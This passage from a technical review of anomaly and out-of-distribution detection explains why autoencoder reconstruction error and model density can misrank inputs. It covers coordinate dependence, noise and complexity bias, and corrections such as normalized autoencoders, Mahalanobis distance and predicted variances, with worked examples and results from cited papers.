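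The theorem assumes weak noise, unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. In the mixture example, such a network's error would keep growing as the input moved outwards past 3, so it would catch distant anomalies. Real networks can have zero error far from the data, because weak noise never moves the training inputs there and so training doesn't make the network follow the formula there. Alain and Bengio show a second spiral network in which the arrows away from the data lead to the wrong places.

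The reconstructions contain information about density, but extracting it takes more than one error. Dividing r(x) − x by σ² gives the slope of the log-density at x, and adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in log-density between its ends. In the mixture, the total from 3 to 0 is −3.8, so the density is about 45 times lower at 0 than at 3. With several features, this works properly only if every path between two points gives the same total, which an ordinary network doesn't guarantee. The claim in *ZigZag* is therefore defensible for the reconstruction function as a whole, but it fails for the size of the error at a single input, which is what a detector normally uses.

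### The part of the likelihood that the error leaves out

Ordinary autoencoders have a related problem, which can be worked out exactly for a linear model. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) turns PCA into a full probability model by assuming that the codes follow a Gaussian distribution and that noise with variance s² makes the data vary slightly in every direction. Yoon and colleagues note that a linear variational autoencoder, which also assumes a distribution over its codes, is equivalent to this model.

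Let c₁, …, c_d be the entries of an input's code and λ₁, …, λ_d their variances in the training data. With the data centred on zero, the fitted model gives

−2 log p(x) = [c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_d²/λ_d] + ‖x − x̂‖²/s² + constant

The bracket measures how unusual the code is, with each entry expressed in units of its standard deviation. The term after it measures what the reconstruction misses. Reconstruction error includes this residual but not the bracket.

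In the earlier diagonal example, two sensors agreed at readings between −1 and 1. If the readings are spread evenly, the code has a variance of 2/3. Suppose the sensors also disagree slightly, with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Input | Code term | Residual term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| (10, 10) | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| (10, 9) | 271 | 50 | 321 |

Under the full model, (10, 10) is far less probable than (0.5, −0.5). But it has a lower reconstruction error, because it is unusual only in its code, which the error does not measure.

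Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, restore the missing part for nonlinear networks. They had noticed that a network trained only on handwritten zeros rebuilt some other digits with less error than about half of the real zeros. Their explanation is that these digits lie near the network's output set but have codes far from the training codes. They therefore add a Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of the bracket above, generalised to codes whose entries vary together:

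anomaly score = α · (Mahalanobis distance of the code from the average training code) + β · (reconstruction error)

The weights α and β are chosen so that both parts of the sum have a standard deviation of 1 on normal validation data. This keeps either part from dominating, but the sum is then no longer a log-likelihood, which would use the squared distance and derive the weights from the noise variance.

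Denouden and colleagues treated each MNIST digit in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. For each digit, they used the code size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, which favours that method. The combined score still had a higher ROC-AUC for eight of the ten digits.

| Normal digit | Error alone | Error and code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
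| 2 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| 7 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 9 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

The mean rose only from 0.917 to 0.928 because of a large drop for the digit 5, where the code had just two numbers. The distance helps most when the code is somewhat too wide. With a code of 64 numbers and the digit 2 as normal, the distance raised the ROC-AUC from 0.696 to 0.937. With 798 numbers, slightly more than the 784 pixels in an image, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.652 to 0.599.

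The distance from the average code is a good measure only if the normal codes form a single cluster. In the mixture of two Gaussians, the average of all the data is 0, so a Mahalanobis distance would rate 0 as the most normal point even though almost no data lie there. Denouden and colleagues tested only one normal digit at a time and left tests with several kinds of normal data for later work.

### Training the error to act as an energy

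Another option is to change the training so that the error has to track density. Yoon and colleagues do this with their normalized autoencoder, which defines a density directly from the reconstruction error:

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω

T is a positive number that sets how quickly density falls as the error grows. Ω is the integral of exp(−error/T) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability one. Under this model, lower error always means higher density, by definition.

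An ordinary autoencoder may not define any density in this way. In the diagonal example, PCA has zero error along an endless line, so Ω is infinite. To avoid this, a normalized autoencoder must reconstruct the training data slightly less accurately. With T = 0.02 and the variances from the example, the best linear network shrinks readings along the diagonal by about 12%. It returns (10, 10) as roughly (8.8, 8.8), with a squared error of 3.0, while (0.5, −0.5) has an error of 0.5. The two errors are now in a ratio of six to one, matching the 300 and 50 in the likelihood table.

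To train a nonlinear version, Yoon and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the training data. Each step changes the network's weights along

average of ∇error over samples from the model − average of ∇error over training examples

where ∇ now refers to the weights. This lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples from the model, which are inputs that the network currently reconstructs well. If the network rebuilds some anomaly accurately, that anomaly has high density under the model, so it should eventually appear among the samples and lose its low error. The two averages cancel once the model's density equals that of the data.

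The samples are hard to find. The usual method starts somewhere and takes many small, slightly random steps towards lower error. Short runs that start from training examples stay near the training data and miss well-reconstructed regions elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues instead first search the code space for codes whose decoded outputs have low error, then take the small steps from those outputs. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search for well-reconstructed anomalies after training, whereas Yoon and colleagues' network learns from what the search finds.

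On a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, a plain autoencoder had small errors in the gaps between the peaks, while the normalized one matched the true density well. Yoon and colleagues then trained on nine MNIST digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly, repeating this for each digit. Normalization raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.677 to 0.955, and raised it from 0.131 to 0.919 for the digit 1. When the short runs started from training examples, the average was only 0.679, so almost all of the gain depends on the search. With CIFAR photographs as normal and SVHN pictures of house numbers as anomalies, normalization raised the ROC-AUC from 0.175 to 0.920. Yoon and colleagues chose the settings using a separate set of artificial images and images from other datasets, so the method had some example anomalies to guide it.

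The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large particle detectors at CERN, tried to avoid using such examples in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*. Its normal data were simulated jets, narrow sprays of particles, from collisions that produce top quarks. The anomalies were jets in which some of the particles are invisible dark matter. Each jet was described by eight numbers, which the plain autoencoder compressed to a code of six. The autoencoder's ROC-AUC rose at the start of training, but fell to about 0.5 as the network got better at rebuilding normal jets. Codes of two to five numbers gave similar results.

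The normalized autoencoder was unstable on these data. Its loss is the average error on normal jets minus the average error on the model's samples, so the network could keep lowering the loss by increasing the errors on the samples, and eventually both averages diverged. The CMS researchers changed the loss to be smallest when the two averages were equal. Detection then improved until about the 4,000th pass through the data, then worsened even though the averages stayed equal. The network had begun to reconstruct a region larger than the one containing normal jets, with the same average error across it.

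The Wasserstein distance between the normal jets and the model's samples did change at that point. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Unlike a comparison of average errors, it depends on where the samples are. The researchers therefore made it the training loss and stopped training where it was lowest. For the dark matter signals they examined, detection was best at about that point, though choosing it required no anomalies. Over a wide range of signals, the new network separated the jets well and matched or outperformed the earlier normalized versions. Its ROC-AUC varied by less than 0.02 between random starts, and it performed equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input.

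This is good evidence that the training objective, rather than a narrow code, can prevent the failure, but it comes from data with only eight features. Calculating the distance took about 90% of the computing time in each training step, and the number of samples it needs grows quickly with the number of features. With eight features, halving the sampling error takes about 2⁸, or 256, times as many samples, according to the convergence rate in the CMS paper. For images, the paper suggests an approximation that needs less computation, but doesn't test it.

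### Foreign images with high density

The normalized autoencoder is designed on the assumption that density is the right thing to track. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models built to estimate density fail at some detection tasks that seem easy. They trained generative models, which learn a density over images and can draw new images from it. Their main model was a flow, a network that maps each image reversibly to a point in a space where the density is Gaussian. They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

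| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about one bit per value means the model gave the house numbers a density roughly 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of the CIFAR photographs. The effect didn't come from a few odd images, and two other types of generative model showed it too. However, a model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR photographs a higher density than house numbers.

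Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's formula, which adds the log-density of the transformed point to a term for how much the network stretches the space around the image. The stretching term accounted for the house numbers' higher density. But when they used a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, the house numbers still had the higher density. They could explain the gap in this simpler flow by the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's log-density. The complexity of the images also matters, as the next section explains.

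One reply is that a high-density input isn't necessarily typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody expects to see it. Sequences with about 60 heads are individually less probable, but there are vastly more of them. Similarly, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) notes that samples from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lie about √d from its centre (about 55 for 3,072 dimensions), although the density is highest at the centre. The paper proposes checking whether an input's log-density is close to the model's average, so that a value can be suspiciously high or low.

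Applied to reconstruction error, the same idea would mean flagging inputs with unusually small errors. That would have caught the artificial digit that Bouman and Heskes decoded, whose error was far below that of any training image. It wouldn't catch anomalies whose errors fall within the normal range. The results for density are also mixed. In the 2019 paper, success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

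Researchers also disagree about whether the models have learned the density correctly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that they probably haven't, and that a model of the wrong shape can put its highest density where there are hardly any data. For example, the best single Gaussian for data from the mixture of two Gaussians has mean 0 and variance 10, and it gives the point 0 a density of 0.126, about 28 times the true value. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that even a simple Gaussian model can reproduce the failures seen in deep ones, and that a broader version of the typicality test works well on the usual comparisons. It concludes that the failures don't by themselves prove that a model's densities are wrong.

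Better density estimates often don't improve detection, which suggests that poor estimates are not the main problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows usually detect out-of-distribution images better than fully trained ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussians to an image classifier's features, then deliberately made the fit worse in steps. Detection improved with every step. They also compared flows of various sizes trained on photographs of faces and found no strong link between how well a flow fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR images.

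Yoon and colleagues blame the design of particular models rather than the use of density. Their normalized autoencoder also ranks images by density, and it scored an ROC-AUC of 0.920 on the same pair of CIFAR photographs and house numbers, while a flow scored 0.260 in their own test. During training, the autoencoder searches for images from outside the training data that it reconstructs well, including the simple ones that other models rate too highly.

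The problem may also be largely confined to images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. Its density gave a mean ROC-AUC of 0.858, the best of 14 methods, compared with 0.772 for PCA. They count a dataset as a failure for density only if most of the other methods beat the flow by a clear margin, because a low score alone may just mean that the dataset is hard. On the yeast dataset, for example, the flow's ROC-AUC was below 0.5, but so was that of most other methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer features, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. They chose each method's settings by its average ROC-AUC on these same datasets, so someone without labelled anomalies should expect somewhat lower figures.

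### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and all lengths in that range are equally common. Every cube has the same density when measured by side length, but the largest cubes have only a ninth of the density of the smallest when measured by volume, because a small change in length changes the volume of a big cube much more. A detector that flags low density would therefore treat the big cubes as unusual only if it used their volumes.

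The general rule for a reversible change of coordinates f in one dimension is

density of f(x) in the new coordinates = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises it. With several features, the change in volume replaces f′. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a method with unlimited data should flag the same anomalies in any such coordinates, since they all contain the same information. Density-based methods violate this principle even when they use the exact density.

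Le Lan and Dinh prove that the choice of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For a true density p and any continuous function s that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible change of coordinates that gives each point x the density s(x). It only has to stretch one feature, by a factor of p/s at each point. If s is constant, all points become equally dense, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate them. With two or more features, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

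Nobody would choose such coordinates by accident, but Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in their image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a very dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the white pixels are so close together in colour, and the black ones cover so many shades, that both have a density of about 0.001. Only the dark grey has a lower density, 0.0001, so a density detector flags pixels that a viewer can hardly tell from black. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) similarly describes a change of variables that moves the anomalies to where normal data are dense, so a search for low density fails.

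Yoon and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if an anomaly is defined as an input from a region where normal data never occur. Its density is then zero, and no reversible change of coordinates can alter that. They think most standard tests use such anomalies, since a classifier can perfectly separate CIFAR photographs from house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical because even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. Many practical anomalies are also rare rather than impossible, such as a restaurant guest at four.

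Le Lan and Dinh find a different remedy more promising, which is to compare the density of normal data, p(x), with the density of anomalies, q(x). Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same. Li and colleagues make the same point about out-of-distribution inputs, and add that this ratio and how common foreign inputs are together determine the probability that an input is foreign. In their example, normal data have a Gaussian density centred on 0 and foreign data one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density detector ranks −3 as more anomalous than 2 because the normal density is much lower there. But foreign data are even less likely than normal data to produce −3. The ratio is about 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2, so 2 is more likely to be foreign.

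Using the ratio requires some idea of what anomalies look like, which a detector trained on normal data lacks. Several fixes for generative models use a substitute for q, such as a model of image backgrounds or the output of a compression program. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists these alongside typicality tests and criticizes them all for still reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers.

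Reconstruction error also depends on coordinates, and even a change of units can alter how it ranks inputs. Changing one sensor's unit from volts to millivolts multiplies its errors by 1,000 and its squared errors by a million, so that sensor can dominate the total even though the machine hasn't changed. The same change divides every probability density by the same number, so it doesn't affect how density ranks inputs. Anyone who uses reconstruction error therefore decides which differences count as large when they scale the features.

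## Why noisy inputs score high and simple inputs score low

Even when every feature has a sensible scale, some inputs are harder to reconstruct than others for reasons unrelated to novelty. A short code can't store random noise, so the noise adds to the reconstruction error however familiar the input is. A smooth or nearly constant input has little detail to reconstruct, so its error can be small even if the training data contained nothing like it.

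Suppose a machine has two sensors. Each sensor's readings scatter around a predictable value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the quiet sensor and 1 for the noisy one. The best possible reconstruction returns the predictable values. The remaining error reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and its expected square is 0.01 for the quiet sensor and 1 for the noisy one.

| Reading | Distance from predictable value | Squared error | Squared error / noise variance |
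|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sensor, typical | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noisy sensor, typical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet sensor, faulty | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Noisy sensor, slightly unlucky | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The fault shifts the quiet sensor's reading by five standard deviations, which Gaussian noise would do less than once in a million readings. Yet the resulting squared error is only a quarter of the noisy sensor's normal squared error. Dividing each sensor's squared error by its noise variance correctly ranks the fault above the ordinary noise.

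Rescaling the features once would be enough if each sensor's noise were constant, but noise often depends on the input. A vibration sensor's readings may be steady when a motor idles and erratic at full speed, so no single scale suits both. *ARES* (2022) found a similar problem in an autoencoder trained on all ten MNIST digits, where errors varied widely both between digits and among images of the same digit. A test image also tended to have a large error when the training images with the nearest codes had large errors. The paper therefore proposes judging an error relative to the errors of those neighbours. An error of 0.9 would be ordinary if the neighbours' errors were around 0.8, while 0.5 would be suspicious if they were around 0.1.

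### Networks that predict their own noise

Another approach is to have the network estimate the noise. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MSS-PAE*, use an autoencoder with two outputs for each feature, a reconstruction μ and a variance σ². Its training loss is

sum over features of [(x − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²]

Apart from a constant, this loss is twice the negative log-density in the earlier Gaussian formula, but with a separate variance for each feature and input instead of one fixed value. The logarithm stops the network from shrinking the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If a feature's expected squared error is e, the average loss e/σ² + ln σ² is smallest when σ² = e, so the best predicted variances for the two sensors are 0.01 and 1.

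Tan and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder with a network that predicts variances, using points along a wave-shaped curve with much more noise in the middle. The noisy points pulled the plain autoencoder's reconstructions off the curve. The network with predicted variances stayed close to the curve and gave the noisy stretch a high variance.

The full loss still gives noisy inputs higher scores. With the best variances, its expected value is 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, for the quiet sensor and 1 + ln 1 = 1 for the noisy one. The logarithm doesn't change the ranking if the noise is the same for every input, because it adds the same amount to every score. If the noise varies, the noisier inputs rank as more anomalous, as they did on the wave. This ranking is correct for a density, because density is lower where the data are more spread out, and Tan and colleagues consider it useful when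 noisy data should count as outliers. To discount noise, the score should include only the error divided by the variance.

*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) also uses a reconstruction term that includes predicted variances, to find unusual records in data on people's choices. It adds a term that measures how far the distribution of an input's code is from a standard Gaussian. This term supplies some of the information about unusual codes that reconstruction error leaves out.

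Tan and colleagues put adjustable weights on the two parts of the loss when they use it as an anomaly score:

anomaly score = sum over features of [α · (x − μ)²/σ² + (1 − α) · ln σ²]

A value of α near 1 emphasises the noise-corrected error, and a value near 0 emphasises the predicted variance. The method also uses mean-shift scoring, which averages an input with its k nearest training examples and compares the reconstruction with that average instead of with the input. In the earlier diagonal example, the model reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly. With four training neighbours near (1, 1), the average is (2.8, 2.8), and the squared error becomes about 104 instead of zero. The score therefore depends on distance from the training data again.

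In a later version of the paper, Tan and colleagues tested both changes on 32 tabular datasets.

| Detector | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.787 |
| Predicted variance, α = 0.9 | 0.815 |
| Predicted variance, α = 0.5 | 0.820 |
| Predicted variance, α = 0.1 | 0.844 |
| Predicted variance, best α for each dataset | 0.873 |
| Plain autoencoder with mean-shift scoring | 0.843 |
| Predicted variance with mean-shift scoring | 0.896 |

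The best fixed weight was 0.1, which puts most of the emphasis on the predicted variance. High predicted noise was therefore useful evidence of an anomaly, contrary to the argument for discounting noise. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the outliers in their unlabelled training data, around which the network predicted high variances. A network trained only on normal examples would have no such outliers to learn from, so these results provide little evidence about how well predicted variances work in that setting.

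Tan and colleagues also used a labelled set, one-third the size of the training data, to choose α, the neighbourhood size and the best of ten random starts. They describe the combined method as a 45% improvement over the best detector that didn't use an autoencoder, which had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.812. The combined method raised the mean by 0.084, which is 45% of the gap between 0.812 and a perfect 1.0.

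### Predicted variances on unfamiliar inputs

The network learns to predict variance only from its errors on the training examples, so its prediction can be wrong for an unfamiliar input. Suppose such an input gives the quiet sensor an error of 1, and the network predicts a variance of 4 instead of 0.01. The squared error divided by the variance is then 0.25 instead of 100, and the detector misses the anomaly. If the predicted variance were far too small, a trivial error would trigger an alarm.

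The 2023 version of *MSS-PAE* acknowledges this limit and calls the predicted variance "meaningless and elusive" when an input's code lies outside the range of codes seen in training. Inside that range, in the paper's examples, the variance was high where data were sparse but low in the empty gap between two wave-shaped groups. Dividing by this low variance made the small reconstruction errors in the gap large enough to notice, but nothing in the loss guarantees low variance in such gaps. Dividing by a variance also cannot help where the error is exactly zero, as at (10, 10).

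A low predicted variance may therefore mean only that the training data near that code had little noise, or that there were no training data there, so it is not a reliable sign that the network has learned to model the input well.

Discounting errors that look like noise can also hide real defects. *SurvAD* (2026), which uses a diffusion model's reconstructions to find defects in images, notes that a faint error may come from ordinary fine detail or from a defect that the model partly reproduced. A second network adjusts each pixel's score based on the input, the reconstruction and the error. Without a limit on its adjustments, this network learned to erase subtle defects, because the artificial defects in its training data couldn't teach it to distinguish them from fine detail. *SurvAD* therefore lets the network raise a score without limit but lower it only slightly.

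### Blurred photographs

To see why simple inputs get low scores, suppose a network takes a row of four pixels, stores the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels, and returns that average for both pixels in the pair.

| Input | Pixels | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texture | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| The same with blur | 5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 |
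| Flat and unusually bright | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 |
| The texture with noise | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The network loses the differences within each pair. Blur shrinks those differences and noise enlarges them, so the error falls with blur and rises with noise, even if the training data contained only the ordinary texture.

Yamaç and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a 10 dB increase means one tenth the squared error. The clean and blurred images showed the same 200 scenes. The ROC-AUC in the table is the mean over seven tests that varied the blur or the clean images.

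| Network | PSNR, clean | PSNR, strongest blur | Mean ROC-AUC for blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 27.59 dB | 37.01 dB | 0.133 |
| Plain autoencoder | 63.04 dB | 62.72 dB | 0.568 |
| Push-and-pull | 43.42 dB | 30.51 dB | 0.889 |
| Push-and-pull with a second autoencoder | 43.07 dB | 31.79 dB | 0.903 |

The variational autoencoder's squared error was almost nine times as large on clean images as on strongly blurred ones. The model discards much of the fine detail in a clean photograph, and a blurred photograph has less detail to discard. The plain autoencoder's code has three numbers for every four in the image, so it reproduces nearly everything, and its error is similar for both kinds of image.

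Reversing the variational autoencoder's scores would raise its ROC-AUC from 0.133 to 0.867, but it would make the network worse at detecting noise. In a separate test on 24 photographs with added noise, the same network had an ROC-AUC of 0.998 without the reversal, which would fall to 0.002 with it. To decide whether to reverse the scores, someone would have to know in advance whether the anomalies were simpler or more complex than normal images.

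The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Yamaç and colleagues trained the other networks on their 8,693 clean images, but they took the variational autoencoder already trained from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also has about 100 times as many parameters as the plain autoencoder. The push-and-pull networks, which learn not to reproduce deliberately disturbed images, were also trained on artificial blur, so the test blur was more realistic but not a wholly new kind of anomaly. On the weakest blur, the plain autoencoder did better than the push-and-pull network, with an ROC-AUC of 0.727 against 0.608.

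### Standing still in an exoskeleton

Low scores for simple inputs can have physical consequences. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) wanted a motorised ankle support to switch off when its wearer made a movement its controller had not learned. They trained an autoencoder on sensor data from nine people walking and jogging, using windows of about one second. They counted sitting, standing, jumping and other activities as unfamiliar.

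No code size meaningfully separated the errors on unfamiliar movements from those on familiar ones, although an intermediate size was expected to work best. Many of the unfamiliar activities involved little movement, and a network can approximate them by returning values near zero for every sensor. Errors on walking were always larger for the people in the validation data than for those in the training data.

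Tourk and colleagues replaced reconstruction error with the local outlier factor of each window's code, which compares how densely training codes surround that code with how densely they surround its neighbours. The codes for walking formed a ring, and stationary activities were easier to distinguish from walking by their codes than by their reconstruction errors. They measured detection with Youden's J, the share of unfamiliar windows caught plus the share of familiar windows accepted, minus 100%, so guessing scores 0% and perfect detection scores 100%.

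The new score reached a J of 84.9% on the validation data, but only 58.5% on test data from three new people, with an ROC-AUC of 0.909. In the test, it caught 94.7% of the unfamiliar windows but wrongly rejected about 36% of the familiar ones, when the training data suggested that the threshold should reject only 0.5%. The code therefore contained information that the error lacked, but the boundary didn't transfer well to new wearers. Another detector, based on disagreement among seven networks that predicted the phase of each step, had a J of 92.3% but needed labelled training data.

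### Measuring the effect of complexity

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) measures how the error depends on complexity in images of particle jets. Top jets, which come from decaying top quarks, usually have three clusters of energy. QCD jets come from lighter quarks or gluons and are usually simpler. Each image has 40 by 40 pixels, most of them zero, so the number of non-zero pixels roughly measures complexity.

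An autoencoder trained on QCD jets had an error on new QCD jets that rose strongly with the number of non-zero pixels. The error also rose for an autoencoder trained and tested on top jets, though less steeply. Pixel count wasn't the only factor, since even the network trained on top jets reconstructed QCD jets better than top jets with the same number of non-zero pixels.

Finke and colleagues then tested whether each network could detect the other kind of jet. The network trained on simple QCD jets detected top jets well, but the one trained on top jets did worse than guessing at detecting QCD jets. The two ROC-AUCs differed by 0.55, and the summary figures imply values of roughly 0.91 and 0.36. Testing only the first direction would have made the autoencoder look like a good general detector. Finke and colleagues recommend swapping the normal and anomalous data to check for what they call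 complexity bias. This bias can be useful when the anomalies of interest are known to be more complex, but researchers searching for unknown particles can't assume that they are.

### Corrections for complexity

A few bright pixels dominated the squared error in the jet images, which was part of the problem. After about 100 passes through the training data, the network reconstructed the four brightest pixels very well but still missed most of the dim ones. Finke and colleagues therefore took the fourth root of every pixel's brightness before training. This raises a value of 0.0001 to 0.1 but leaves 1 unchanged, so dim pixels contribute more to the error.

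The difference between the two ROC-AUCs fell from 0.55 to 0.06, with both now near 0.7. Detection of QCD jets became possible, but detection of top jets got considerably worse. The relation between error and pixel count also reversed, so images with few non-zero pixels now tended to have larger errors. None of the networks trained on top jets with rescaled brightness beat a detector that only flagged images with few non-zero pixels. The correction made the results more balanced without making the network much better at recognising the jets it had trained on.

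For generative models, which can rate simple foreign images as more likely than familiar ones, the Input Complexity method uses a compression program. It takes the number of bits per value implied by the model's density and subtracts the number that the compressor needs:

anomaly score = −log₂ p(x)/n − compressed bits/n

Here n is the number of values in the image. Suppose a model trained on photographs uses 3.5 bits per value for a photograph and 2.4 for a simpler picture of a house number, while the compressor uses 5 and 3 for the same two images. Subtracting the compressor's figures from the model's gives corrected scores of −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now correctly ranks as more anomalous.

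*Resultant* (2024) shows that the same correction reduces the average separation when the familiar images are the simpler ones. Suppose a model trained on house numbers needs 2 bits per value for house numbers and 3.5 for photographs. These scores correctly rank the photographs as less familiar. The correction subtracts 3 from the house numbers' score and 5 from the photographs', giving −1 and −1.5, which reverses the ranking. *Resultant* therefore adds a penalty for inputs that are more complex than the average training example.

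Reconstruction error isn't measured in bits, so subtracting a compressed length from it would also require choosing how much error corresponds to one bit. The Gaussian formula for the error provides a conversion, but it depends on the assumed noise variance, and the wrong variance would make the correction too large or too small.

Changing the training avoids this choice. In *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2022) applied a normalized autoencoder to the same two kinds of jet. Its training raises the error on any input outside the training data that it reconstructs well. The researchers present it as the first autoencoder to identify anomalous jets whether they are simpler or more complex than the normal ones. It also outperformed the other available autoencoders at the easier task of telling top jets from QCD jets, so treating simple and complex anomalies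 more evenly didn't make it worse at that task.

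## Whether the error measures uncertainty from lack of data

Even if noise and complexity did not affect reconstruction error, it might still not measure epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the variation among functions that the training data and the assumed model structure still allow. Reconstruction error is defined differently, as the difference between one network's output and its input.

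A Gaussian process turns this definition into a formula. It starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it to agree with the data. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With one noise-free training point x₀ and a variance of 1 everywhere beforehand, the remaining variance at x is

1 − k(x, x₀)²

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length over which values stay similar. The variance is then 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. In this model, uncertainty from lack of data depends only on distance, so reconstruction error could measure both.

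But the kernel determines which inputs count as close. Suppose we know the temperature in a flat at noon, and ℓ is three hours. The variance is 0.63 at three o'clock and 0.98 at six. A kernel for daily cycles could treat noon today and noon tomorrow as the same point, so the variance would return to zero after 24 hours. The formula for the variance doesn't include the temperature itself, so a reading of 15 degrees leaves the same uncertainty as one of 25. The readings affect the variance only if someone uses them to choose the kernel.

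With a linear kernel, the variance can equal a reconstruction error. Using this kernel means assuming that the unknown quantity is a weighted sum of the features, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with independent weights of variance 1. In the earlier diagonal example, suppose we have observed y without noise at (1, 1). The remaining variance is 0 at (10, 10) and 0.5 at both (0.5, −0.5) and (10, 9). These values equal PCA's squared errors at the same points. Young gives the general formula, in which the variance is proportional to the squared distance from the space spanned by the training inputs. That squared distance is PCA's squared error if the data have mean zero and PCA keeps every direction in which they vary.

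PCA's zero error at (10, 10) therefore correctly measures uncertainty for somebody who knows that y is linear, because the value at (1, 1) determines the value at (10, 10). If y might be nonlinear, its value at (10, 10) could be very uncertain, but PCA's error would still be zero.

### Should uncertainty grow with distance?

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a good uncertainty estimate has to reflect distance from the training data, a property it calls distance awareness. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) defines this property as uncertainty that changes monotonically with a suitable distance between an input and the training examples.

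Their argument is about the worst case. Training data provide no information about the correct labels outside the region they come from, so a cautious classifier should prepare for the least favourable labels there. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If the other class is correct, the squared error is 0.81. With a probability of 0.5, it is 0.25 whichever class is correct, and no other forecast has a smaller worst-case error. The best strategy overall is therefore

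prediction = (chance that the input is in the training region) · (learned prediction) + (chance that it is outside) · (equal probability for every class)

Suppose a digit classifier assigns a 95% probability to the digit 7, and there is an 80% chance that the image comes from the training region. The combined probability of a 7 is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.1, or 78%. This formula uses the chance that an input is in the training region, so distance is useful only to the extent that it indicates that chance.

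Ordinary networks can lose information about distance because they sometimes map very different inputs to almost the same internal representation, a problem called feature collapse. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how much each layer can distort distances and replace the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. In a small example with two crescent-shaped classes, the classifier was still confident in places far from the data with either change alone, but not with both. Autoencoders have some protection against feature collapse because if the encoder gives a strange input an ordinary code, the decoder returns an ordinary output, and the error is large.

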